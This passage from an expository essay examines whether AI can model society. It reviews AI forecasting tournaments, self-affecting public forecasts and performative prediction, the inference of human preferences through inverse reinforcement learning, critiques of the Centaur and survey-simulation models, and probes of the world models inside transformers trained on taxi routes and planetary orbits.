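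They expect life outcomes to be generally hard to predict, except perhaps over a very short period, such as a day, or when the outcome has a simple predictor. For example, an outcome may change so slowly that its last value is a good guide to the next.

### AI forecasts of public events

AI systems have become much better at forecasting public events, such as elections, prices and company results. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of its questions come from data series such as interest rates and stock prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of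 superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

The institute adds that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* puts more emphasis on this limitation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but it also points out that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are known to improve accuracy.

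Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of an old baseline by having humans and AI systems forecast the same new questions, with the humans' answers hidden from the AI systems. In its spring 2026 tournament, typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. A team of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points per question below a team of ten professional forecasters, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. A year earlier the bots had trailed by 20.03 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap in the following tournament was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

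On 5 September 2026, an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates he spent less than 150 hours building it. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered events no more than four months ahead. But the systems were forecasting events that had not yet happened, whereas many earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters were based on tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, casts doubt on those claims because a system may have picked up the answers from its training data or from a search.

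The results are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast public events over a few months about as well as the best people do, but weaker evidence that these systems have a good model of society. On ForecastBench's market questions, a system receives the current market price, which already combines the opinions of many traders. A system that copied this price would rank near the top without knowing anything about society. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the price by August, and that 442 had done worse. The 527 include the superforecasters' median, which came close, as did Cassi's system. Correcting for so many tests makes the standard very strict, so a small real advantage could go unnoticed.

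A model that matches the best human forecasters may still be far from perfect. Forecasts are commonly measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). Always answering 50% gives 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, equivalent to being off by about 28 percentage points on every question. Nobody knows how much lower the score could go. Theory and simulation suggest that detailed weather forecasts are possible only about two to three weeks ahead, but there is no comparable estimate for politics.

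The success with public events is consistent with the failure with individual lives. Tournament questions mostly have the features that Lundberg and colleagues list as exceptions, since they cover only the next few months and often concern a number whose last value is a good guide. Many also concern totals, in which individual surprises cancel out. If each of 10,000 families independently has a 6% risk of eviction, the number evicted will usually be within about 24 of the expected 600, even if nobody can predict which families will be evicted. A recession would make that estimate too low by raising every family's risk at once.

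### What the tournaments leave out

A world model has to predict what follows an action, but tournament questions nearly always ask what will happen without specifying one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

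Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what effect a decision would have. Astral Codex Ten's example is whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes only because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and then persist into 2027. Voters would then learn nothing from the forecast about the effect of electing them. To measure how well AI systems can distinguish correlation from causation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. The method is sensible, but researchers can't rerun a real country's history, so they will have to assume that what they learn from the game carries over.

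The tournaments also contain few long-range questions, because researchers would have to wait years for the answers. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, which affects many other long-range questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, one of their failures was a forecast in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year.

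Finally, forecasts with a large audience can affect what they predict, though a Metaculus bot's forecast of Tesla's deliveries does not affect the deliveries. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says AI forecasts are "probably already having a small impact" on markets because customers use them to trade.

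### When a public forecast can be correct

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. A correct forecast exists if the public's reaction is continuous, meaning that a slightly different forecast produces only a slightly different outcome.

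Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's share of the vote, and the candidate then receives a share R(p). The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so the result can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. The difference R(p) − p is therefore at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If R is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct.

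Suppose some supporters stay at home when their candidate seems to be doing well, so that

R(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p

Setting this equal to p gives 1.4p = 0.7, so the correct forecast is 0.5. If the pollster ignored the reaction and published 0.7, the candidate would receive only 0.42. If she publishes 0.5, he receives 0.5, even though every voter has seen the forecast and some have reacted to it.

Now suppose that supporters react only to whether the forecast reaches one half:

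R(p) = 0.4 if p is at least 0.5, and 0.6 otherwise

If the pollster publishes a forecast of 0.5 or more, the result is 0.4, and if the forecast is below 0.5, the result is 0.6, so no public forecast can be correct. The pollster does best by publishing 0.5, which misses by ten percentage points. This is the same problem as the contrary box in the proofs about embedded predictors, with an electorate in place of the red and green lights.

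A real electorate's response to a forecast is never perfectly continuous, because each voter either votes or doesn't. But if voters change their minds at many different forecast values, each change moves the result by only one vote, and some forecast will be correct to within about one vote. If many voters change their minds at the same value, there may be no forecast that accurate. An obvious shared threshold is the point where the predicted winner changes, so the problem is most likely in close elections, where people want forecasts most.

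A continuous reaction can also make more than one forecast correct. Suppose that when a newspaper predicts that a fraction p of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money, a fraction 3p² − 2p³ of them do so. Predictions of 0, one half and 1 are then all correct. The newspaper would be right whether it predicted that nobody would withdraw or that everybody would, but the second prediction would ruin the bank. Because the solution is not unique, the forecasting problem fails Hadamard's second condition for a well-posed problem.

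### Learning how people will react

The 1954 result shows that a correct forecast exists, but the pollster can calculate it only if she knows how voters will react to it. Past elections may not reveal this, especially if nobody published forecasts for them. Robert Lucas made a similar objection in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) to the economic models that governments used to predict the effects of new policies. The models relied on relationships in past data. Lucas argued that those relationships depended on people's expectations, which would change when the policy changed.

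For example, suppose that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation), in per cent

Suppose that while people expect 2% inflation, unemployment is 5% at that rate and falls by half a point for each extra point of inflation. A government that relies on this pattern in its records might raise inflation permanently to 6%, hoping to reduce unemployment to 3%. Once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%. The government's model left expectations out of its state, the set of variables it uses to describe the economy. Adding them corrects the error, but only if the model can also predict how expectations form. This is a serious difficulty for a universal model that learns from records, because its users will want to try policies that the records don't contain.

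Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called performative prediction, after a 2020 paper of the same name by Perdomo and colleagues. A company releases a model, people react to it, and the company retrains the model on the new data. A model is "stable" if retraining it on the data that follows its release would leave it unchanged. The pollster's forecast of 0.5 in the continuous example is stable.

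*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the condition under which repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle on a single stable model:

ε < γ / β

ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise, γ measures how sharply it curves around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly its slope changes when the model or the data change. If the pollster's loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the condition is that ε is below 1. With R(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p, ε is 0.4. If she starts at 0.7 and each time publishes the previous result, her forecasts are 0.7, 0.42, 0.532, 0.487 and 0.505. The error shrinks by 60% each time.

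With a stronger reaction, however, ordinary retraining can move away from a correct public forecast. Suppose R(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p for forecasts between 0.1 and 0.9. The correct forecast is still 0.5, but ε is now 1.2. A pollster who starts at 0.6 will publish 0.38, then 0.644, then 0.327, moving further from 0.5 each time. In the example with the threshold at one half, retraining alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 forever.

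*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining settles on a stable prediction for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. If the pollster in the example with ε = 1.2 publishes the average of the last two results instead of the latest result, her forecasts still swing above and below 0.5, but the swings shrink and she ends up at the correct value. All of this assumes that voters react the same way every time. Voters who have seen several bad forecasts may start to ignore the pollster, and then the reaction she is learning no longer exists.

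Settling also doesn't guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one available, even when the condition for settling holds. An invented example shows how. A shop chooses how much to promote a product, θ, between 0 and 1. Demand is 0.75θ, revenue is θ times demand, and promotion costs θ²/2. Each month the shop chooses the θ that would be most profitable if demand stayed at last month's level, which is a θ equal to that demand. Starting from θ = 1, it chooses 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and so on towards zero. Profit is 0.25θ², so it falls from 0.25 towards zero, even though the shop responds correctly to the latest data every month. The shop treats demand as fixed, but a world model used for planning would have to predict how the shop's own choice changes demand.

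### Private, conditional and randomised forecasts

The simplest way around a self-affecting forecast is to keep it private. The pollster in the threshold example could then still know the outcome, as with the contrary box. But privacy removes much of the forecast's practical value, because people want forecasts in order to act on them. A candidate who reads a private forecast and changes his campaign is reacting to it, just as the voters would have. Privacy works best when the users are few and have little influence on the outcome, and a universal model with millions of customers would not meet those conditions.

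The pollster can also make her forecast conditional on what she publishes. She can say that the candidate will receive 0.4 of the vote if she publishes 0.5 or more, and 0.6 if she publishes less. Both statements are true, and together they fully describe how the electorate will react to her number. They are part of a transition function in which publishing is the action, so a world model can in principle predict its own influence. But she may not be able to publish the two statements, since voters might react to those as well. She would then have to predict the result of publishing the pair, which is the original problem again. Such a model would also be hard to test, because each election shows the result of only one announcement.

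She could also choose her forecast at random. Suppose there are many districts like the one in the threshold example, and she tosses a coin for each to decide whether to publish 0.5 or 0.499. The candidates receive 0.4 of the vote where she publishes 0.5, and 0.6 where she publishes 0.499. Over all the districts, the average forecast is 0.4995 and the average result is about 0.5, so her forecasts are almost exactly right on average. That is enough for some purposes, such as estimating a party's national total. But the forecast for every district is wrong by about ten points, and anyone who separates the two groups will notice.

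When the threshold example has no correct public forecast, none of the three produces one. Better data or a larger network can't help, because the failure is logical. For such questions, a universal model in the sense of a best possible predictor fails Hadamard's first condition, because there is no correct answer for it to publish.

A question has no correct public forecast only if a large audience pays attention to the forecast and behaviour changes suddenly at some shared threshold. Most questions about society don't meet both conditions. Next year's births and next quarter's car deliveries have correct public forecasts, because hardly anyone will have a child or buy a car to confirm or defeat a prediction. Many close elections probably have one too, since voters differ in what would change their minds. The number of questions without a correct public forecast depends on how many people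 consult and believe the forecaster, so a model that earned everyone's trust by being accurate would increase that number.

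## Whether behaviour reveals what people intend

A café owner who has served a customer tea every morning for a year can be almost sure that she will order it tomorrow, even if he doesn't know whether she loves tea, avoids coffee on her doctor's advice or orders out of habit. Her reason doesn't affect that prediction, but it matters if he wants to do her a favour or starts selling decaffeinated coffee. She may switch to decaf if she has been avoiding caffeine, but probably won't if she loves tea. A universal world model has to cover what people intend as well as what they do, so its designers need some way to infer people's wants from records of their behaviour.

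### Inferring a goal from choices

The standard mathematical method for inferring intent from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and a program searches for the policy with the highest total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an observed policy and searches for the reward function behind it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the idea to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover the cost function that an optimal controller was minimising. They add that Stuart Russell recognised in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed. For example, a reward function that gives every action the same score fits any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal.

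In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell got round this by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Their method assumes that the person acts optimally, but people forget things, put things off and misjudge their chances. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann therefore split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which is everything that turns wants into actions, including biases. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

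Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. At least three pairs of reward function and planner fit:

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants tea and gets what she wants | 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward | tea |
| She wants coffee and always defeats herself | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward | tea |
| She doesn't care and acts from pure habit | 0 | 0 | takes tea whatever the rewards | tea |

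A friend buying her a drink should buy tea if the first explanation is right and coffee if the second is. If she acts from pure habit, either drink will do.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner that acts purely from habit produces the same policy whatever the reward function. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what a person would do in every possible state. If a waiter offers a woman cocoa as an extra option, she would make the same choice whether she picks the drink she likes most or has exactly the opposite preferences and picks the one she likes least.

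A helper also has no safe choice. Suppose the drink she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. A helper who brings tea with probability q falls short of the best result by 2(1 − q) on average if she wants tea, and by 2q if she wants coffee. Whatever q is, one of these shortfalls is at least 1, half the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that this holds in general when nothing restricts the reward function.

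### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the self-defeating tea drinker, even though most people would dismiss her as far-fetched and expect such a preference to exclude her. They measure an explanation's simplicity as Solomonoff did, by the length of the shortest program that describes it.

Reversing the rewards and the planner together takes only a few extra bits, so the self-defeating explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and may be no longer. A programmer can write "score the drinks and take the highest" or "score the drinks and take the lowest" in the same number of lines, so a reader can't tell from the code's length whether a high score means that she wants the drink.

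No explanation of her behaviour can be much simpler than habit. Suppose the shortest program for a sensible planner and reward function is 1,000 bits long. Another program could run it, record the resulting choices and label them as pure habit. If that adds 50 bits, the habit explanation needs at most 1,050. But an explanation that people would accept as reasonable probably contains a lot that her choices alone don't determine, such as which of them were mistakes and how bad each mistake was.

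Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that reasonable explanations are more complex. They support this with examples and with the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule. If the conjecture is false, the reasonable explanation could be the shortest, and an explanation 50 bits longer would get far less weight, because Solomonoff's weights halve with every bit. The argument also requires a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. The case for the self-defeating explanation is the more secure half of their result because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

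People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this is because people share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine can't deduce these assumptions from behaviour, so its designers would have to supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers only behaviour, and a brain recording might show whether the woman compares the drinks or reaches for the tea automatically. But a researcher would still have to assume which brain signals represent wanting.

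### What remains open when rationality is known

Now suppose the observer knows exactly how imperfect the woman is. Cao and colleagues study agents that choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones, in a precise proportion. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, γ the weight on rewards one step later, and λ the amount of randomness in the choices. The reward functions that fit the policy are then exactly those of the form

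f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

The function v gives the total future reward the agent expects from each state, and an observer of the policy can choose v freely. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward function has 100 numbers. The policy fixes 80 of them, leaving 20 free, one for each state.

Suppose the woman has tea at home on 80% of mornings and walks to a café for coffee on the rest. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, her enjoyment of tea minus her enjoyment of coffee is

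ln(0.8 / 0.2) + 0.9 × (v(café) − v(home))

If being at the café afterwards is worth as much to her as being at home, she enjoys tea more than coffee by 1.39. If being at home is worth 2 more to her, that difference becomes 1.39 − 1.8 = −0.41, so she prefers the taste of coffee and drinks tea because she would rather stay in.

An observer can find out which is true by giving her a coffee machine. Both drinks now leave her at home, so the future values cancel. If she likes tea better by 1.39, she will still choose it 80% of the time, but if she likes coffee better by 0.41, she will choose coffee about 60% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or with two discount rates in suitable cases, determines the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on choices. They warn that if the two environments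 have nearly the same effects, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

This kind of ambiguity can cause wrong predictions. A model that wrongly assumes the woman loves tea will predict her present behaviour perfectly but fail when the coffee machine arrives. Cao and colleagues compare this to Lucas's objection to economic models. By contrast, the explanation that her behaviour is self-defeating correctly predicts what she does in every environment, so no experiment on her behaviour can expose it. But a helper who relied on it would do exactly the wrong thing.

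Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which ambiguities remain for many kinds of data. Perfectly rational behaviour leaves more ambiguity than noisy behaviour, because the frequency of mistakes contains information. If an agent's noise follows a known formula, choosing tea 73% of the time means that tea is better than the alternative by 1 unit, and 95% means about 3 units. An agent that never made mistakes would choose tea every time in both cases. For the same reason, noisy comparisons between courses of events can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. Combining two kinds of data always reduces the ambiguity if each resolves something the other doesn't, but Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds leave similar ambiguities unless the environment also varies.

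They also prove that wherever the transition probabilities change in a new environment, the reward that an observer has learned may be wrong by any amount. Suppose a drinks machine gives hot tea half the time and cold tea half the time, and an observer learns from the data that pressing its button is worth 5 to the woman. Hot tea might be worth 10 and cold tea nothing, or the other way round, so pressing the button on a new machine that always gives hot tea could be worth 10 or nothing. This doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues, who assume that each action has the same average reward in both environments. That assumption fails here because the reward for pressing the button depends on which tea comes out.

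All these results assume that the observer has the right formula for the person's mistakes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human behaviour rarely fits the standard formulas perfectly, so even if an observer can infer a single intention from a real person's behaviour, that inference is only as reliable as the assumed formula.

### Preferences that depend on the question

So far the woman has had a fixed reward function, whether or not anyone can discover it. But psychologists have found cases in which people seem to construct a preference when someone asks for it, so there may be nothing fixed to discover. Armstrong and Mindermann cite several. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in 2004 that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. Schuman and Ludwig found in 1983 that the order of questions could change people's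 assessments of their own values. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles on which people disagree about the rational answer. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side.

A shopper might pay £12 for a box of chocolates after writing down a high number, but only £8 after writing down a low one. A model that includes the number in its state can predict both prices. But there may be no single correct figure for what the chocolates were worth to her beforehand. In that case, asking for one fails the first of Hadamard's conditions for a well-posed problem, that a solution exists.

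The evidence doesn't show that preferences in general are made up on the spot. The shopper might firmly believe that the chocolates are worth between £8 and £12, and certainly not £500. She might even have an exact price in mind that the number distorts, as economists who describe anchoring as a bias would say. Her choices fit a fixed preference with a biased planner as well as they fit a preference made up on the spot, so here too behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right.

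### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made the broadest attempt so far to predict individual choices with one model. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text, covering more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. They then further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on data from 90% of the participants. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and the choices so far.

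For participants outside its training data, Centaur's score was equivalent to giving their actual choices a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised models from cognitive science. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a two-option gambling task. On logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training data, the equivalent probability was 19%, against 15% for Llama. Training on many tasks therefore helped with an unfamiliar one, but participants' answers were still hard to predict.

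Critics object that predicting the next choice is too easy a test. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, describe a two-option task in which the better option changes halfway through. If a person switches once in 100 choices, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99, but the same model will never switch when it generates the choices itself.

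When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play a task of this kind on its own, it adapted only weakly after the change, and in some runs not at all. Llama predicted the choices less well than Centaur but produced more realistic behaviour. The comparison data came from a standard learning model, though, so this test doesn't directly compare Centaur with people. They used human data for a second task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left, and Centaur failed to reproduce that pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like scores and exploration from Centaur on the same task. The two teams summarised the behaviour differently, which may explain the disagreement. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

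Other tests examine whether Centaur uses the task at all. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* removed or falsified the instructions in Centaur's input and reported a fundamental limitation in how the model understands instructions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* suggests that it predicts choices without working through the tasks. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. Critics told *Science* (O'Grady, 2025) that it recalls too many digits and responds at superhuman speed.

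Centaur still has uses despite these failures. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories AI agents built from Centaur's simulated choices can carry over to real people. But Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, has a good case for calling Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur has even less to offer on intent. In many of these experiments, the researchers tell participants what to aim for, usually to earn as many points as possible, so a model can predict the choices well without inferring what anyone wants.

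### Simulating particular people

Surveys come closer to the question because they ask people directly about their values. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The paper first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Its best-known result, as reported in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), is that the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes, 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers when asked again.

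That 85% is easy to misread because predictions that use no information about individuals also score fairly high on the same scale. In the revised version, which uses a newer model (Claude Opus 5.5), participants who answered the same questions again two weeks later gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. The interview-based simulations matched their original answers 69.4% of the time, which is 87% of that rate. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would match 59.3%, or 75% on the same scale. Adding each person's answers to other survey questions raised the simulations' accuracy to 72.8%.

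The improvement over the most common answer is real, but much of it comes from linking one thing people say about themselves to another. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain direct answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more.

They also had participants play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

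| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Participants' own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |
| Average choice of the whole sample | 0.28 |
| Simulation from age, sex and other demographics | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 0.29 |

Interviewing people for hours about their lives and values therefore did not improve predictions of what they did with money. Training a model on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but mostly by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. The simulated players were also more selfishly rational than the real ones. A model of intent would have to explain why what people say differs from what they do, which neither the survey score nor the game score does.

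The simulations also exaggerated the effects of experiments. In replications of five published studies with the same participants, the typical simulated effect was 8.2 times too large when the model had only demographic data and 4.9 times too large when it had the interview and survey. The simulations ranked the five effects in nearly the right order, which is encouraging, but five studies is a very small sample.

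Peng and colleagues had raised similar objections in 2025, after testing "digital twins" of survey respondents in 19 studies. Park and colleagues reproduced one of Peng's main criticisms, finding that simulations based on demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61% of the time. Adding richer data did make the simulations more individual, as those based on the interview and survey agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Price is not the obstacle, since *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) reran Peng's 19 studies with 5,700 simulated responses for about $60.

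Even perfect scores on all these tests would not reveal what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the observer can already predict everything a person will do. A flawless Centaur, or a flawless simulation of each person in the survey, would meet that assumption, but its predictions would still be consistent with every possible reward function.

### When one answer isn't needed

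Skalse and colleagues answer much of this by pointing out that an observer can predict or help someone without knowing the one true reward function, provided that all the functions that fit the data lead to the same decision. If the woman always has tea at home and a robot is to make her usual drink, it doesn't matter whether she loves the taste or prefers to stay in. They show that, given the right assumptions about how people choose, the ambiguity left by most kinds of data doesn't affect the choice of the best policy in a fixed environment.

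The reply works well for prediction as long as the model has seen people in enough different circumstances, but it works for assistance only if somebody supplies an assumption about rationality. The assumption that people usually try to get what they want is enough to rule out the self-defeating tea drinker. It doesn't settle the case of a man who smokes every day and says he wants to stop. He may want to smoke and say otherwise out of politeness, or he may want to stop and keep failing. Two assistants that predict his behaviour equally well could therefore act in opposite ways. One that assumes he gets what he wants will order his cigarettes, while one that believes he wants to stop will hide them.

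A single trained system could therefore predict what people do very well, across many domains, and still not yield a unique account of what they intend. Its designers would have to choose an account on other grounds, and if a person has no settled wish either way, no account would be the correct one.

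## Experiments on whether trained networks learn one consistent model

Most proposals for a universal world model describe a single broad network. That network might contain one consistent model of the world, or thousands of separate rules of thumb that give good predictions in familiar cases and contradict each other elsewhere. The difference would matter as soon as someone used the network to plan something new. Nobody has a correct model of a society to compare a network with, so researchers have mostly tested networks on streets, board games and simulated physics, where they know exactly what a correct model would contain.

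### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The networks never saw a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and learned only to predict the next turn. They gave excellent directions, and one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

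At the time, researchers often tested such networks by checking whether the next move they predicted was legal. Vafa and colleagues show that this test is too easy, using a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 rows high, a program that stores nothing about the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

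They therefore introduced two stricter measures. *Compression* tests whether a network treats two routes to the same place alike. For example, "north, east" and "east, north" might lead to the same corner, where a driver can continue north but not east. The network scores 1 for that pair if it allows the same continuations after both routes, and 0 if it allows "east" after only one of them.

*Distinction* tests whether a network separates different places. Suppose a driver can go "north" or "west, west" from one corner and can do neither from another. A network whose predictions reflect only the difference about "north" has a recall of 0.5. Its precision is the share of the differences in its predictions that really exist. The results were:

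| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with street lengths varied | 31 million | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Variety in the data seems to have mattered more than quantity. Training on ten times as many near-shortest routes barely changed the scores, while training on random walks, which are more varied, improved them greatly. But the random-walk dataset was also three times as large as the larger set of near-shortest routes, so quantity may explain some of the improvement.

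Networks with lower scores also gave directions that failed more easily after a detour. The researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, as if a road were closed. When they replaced 10% of turns, the network trained on shortest routes completed only 6% of its routes validly, while the network trained on random walks still completed nearly all of its routes. When they replaced 75% of turns, the random-walk network's success rate fell to 51%.

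They also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors don't easily explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate was much closer to the real one.

### The map inside the taxi network

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internal signals of the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026). From those signals, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also changed the signals to place the taxi next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn then led to the destination at least once, which is good evidence that the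 network uses these signals to choose turns.

The researchers also found the streets in the network, though less cleanly. They inserted the signal for one intersection, gave the network a turn as input and measured how much the signals for other intersections grew. The correct intersection's signal grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. The network also has a "goal compass", a signal for the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant places.

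A network with a good map can still produce impossible streets if it loses track of the taxi's position. The signals for more than 4,500 intersections overlap in a small part of the network's internal space. When the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may output a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar signals.

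The tests made harmful errors more likely. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their destination, but the rides used to produce the strange map started 32 moves away. The taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go in 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test data. The network made an illegal move on 8.5% of the test rides. Strengthening its signal for the taxi's true position, or suppressing the signals that interfered with it, made illegal moves much less likely.

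Beckmann and colleagues also re-examined the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network's internal position was correct after both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away but kept the routes the same, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the internal position was still correct 99.8% of the time. The score therefore depended heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride was.

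This convincingly corrects the claim that the random-walk network had no coherent map. It doesn't make the directions any safer to follow, since an illegal turn is just as dangerous whether the network has a bad map or has lost its position on a good one. Like the certificates of Lu and colleagues, the method also needs a trusted reference, in this case the true map of Manhattan.

### Simulated planets

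In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

The inductive bias probe tests how a network generalises from a little new data. In one example, a counter moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, so the sequences "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. The researchers assign each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the network further on 100 labelled sequences and see how it labels others. If the network has learned to track positions, it should give those two sequences the same label. Over many random labellings, it should give different labels to sequences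 that end at different positions about as often as expected by chance.

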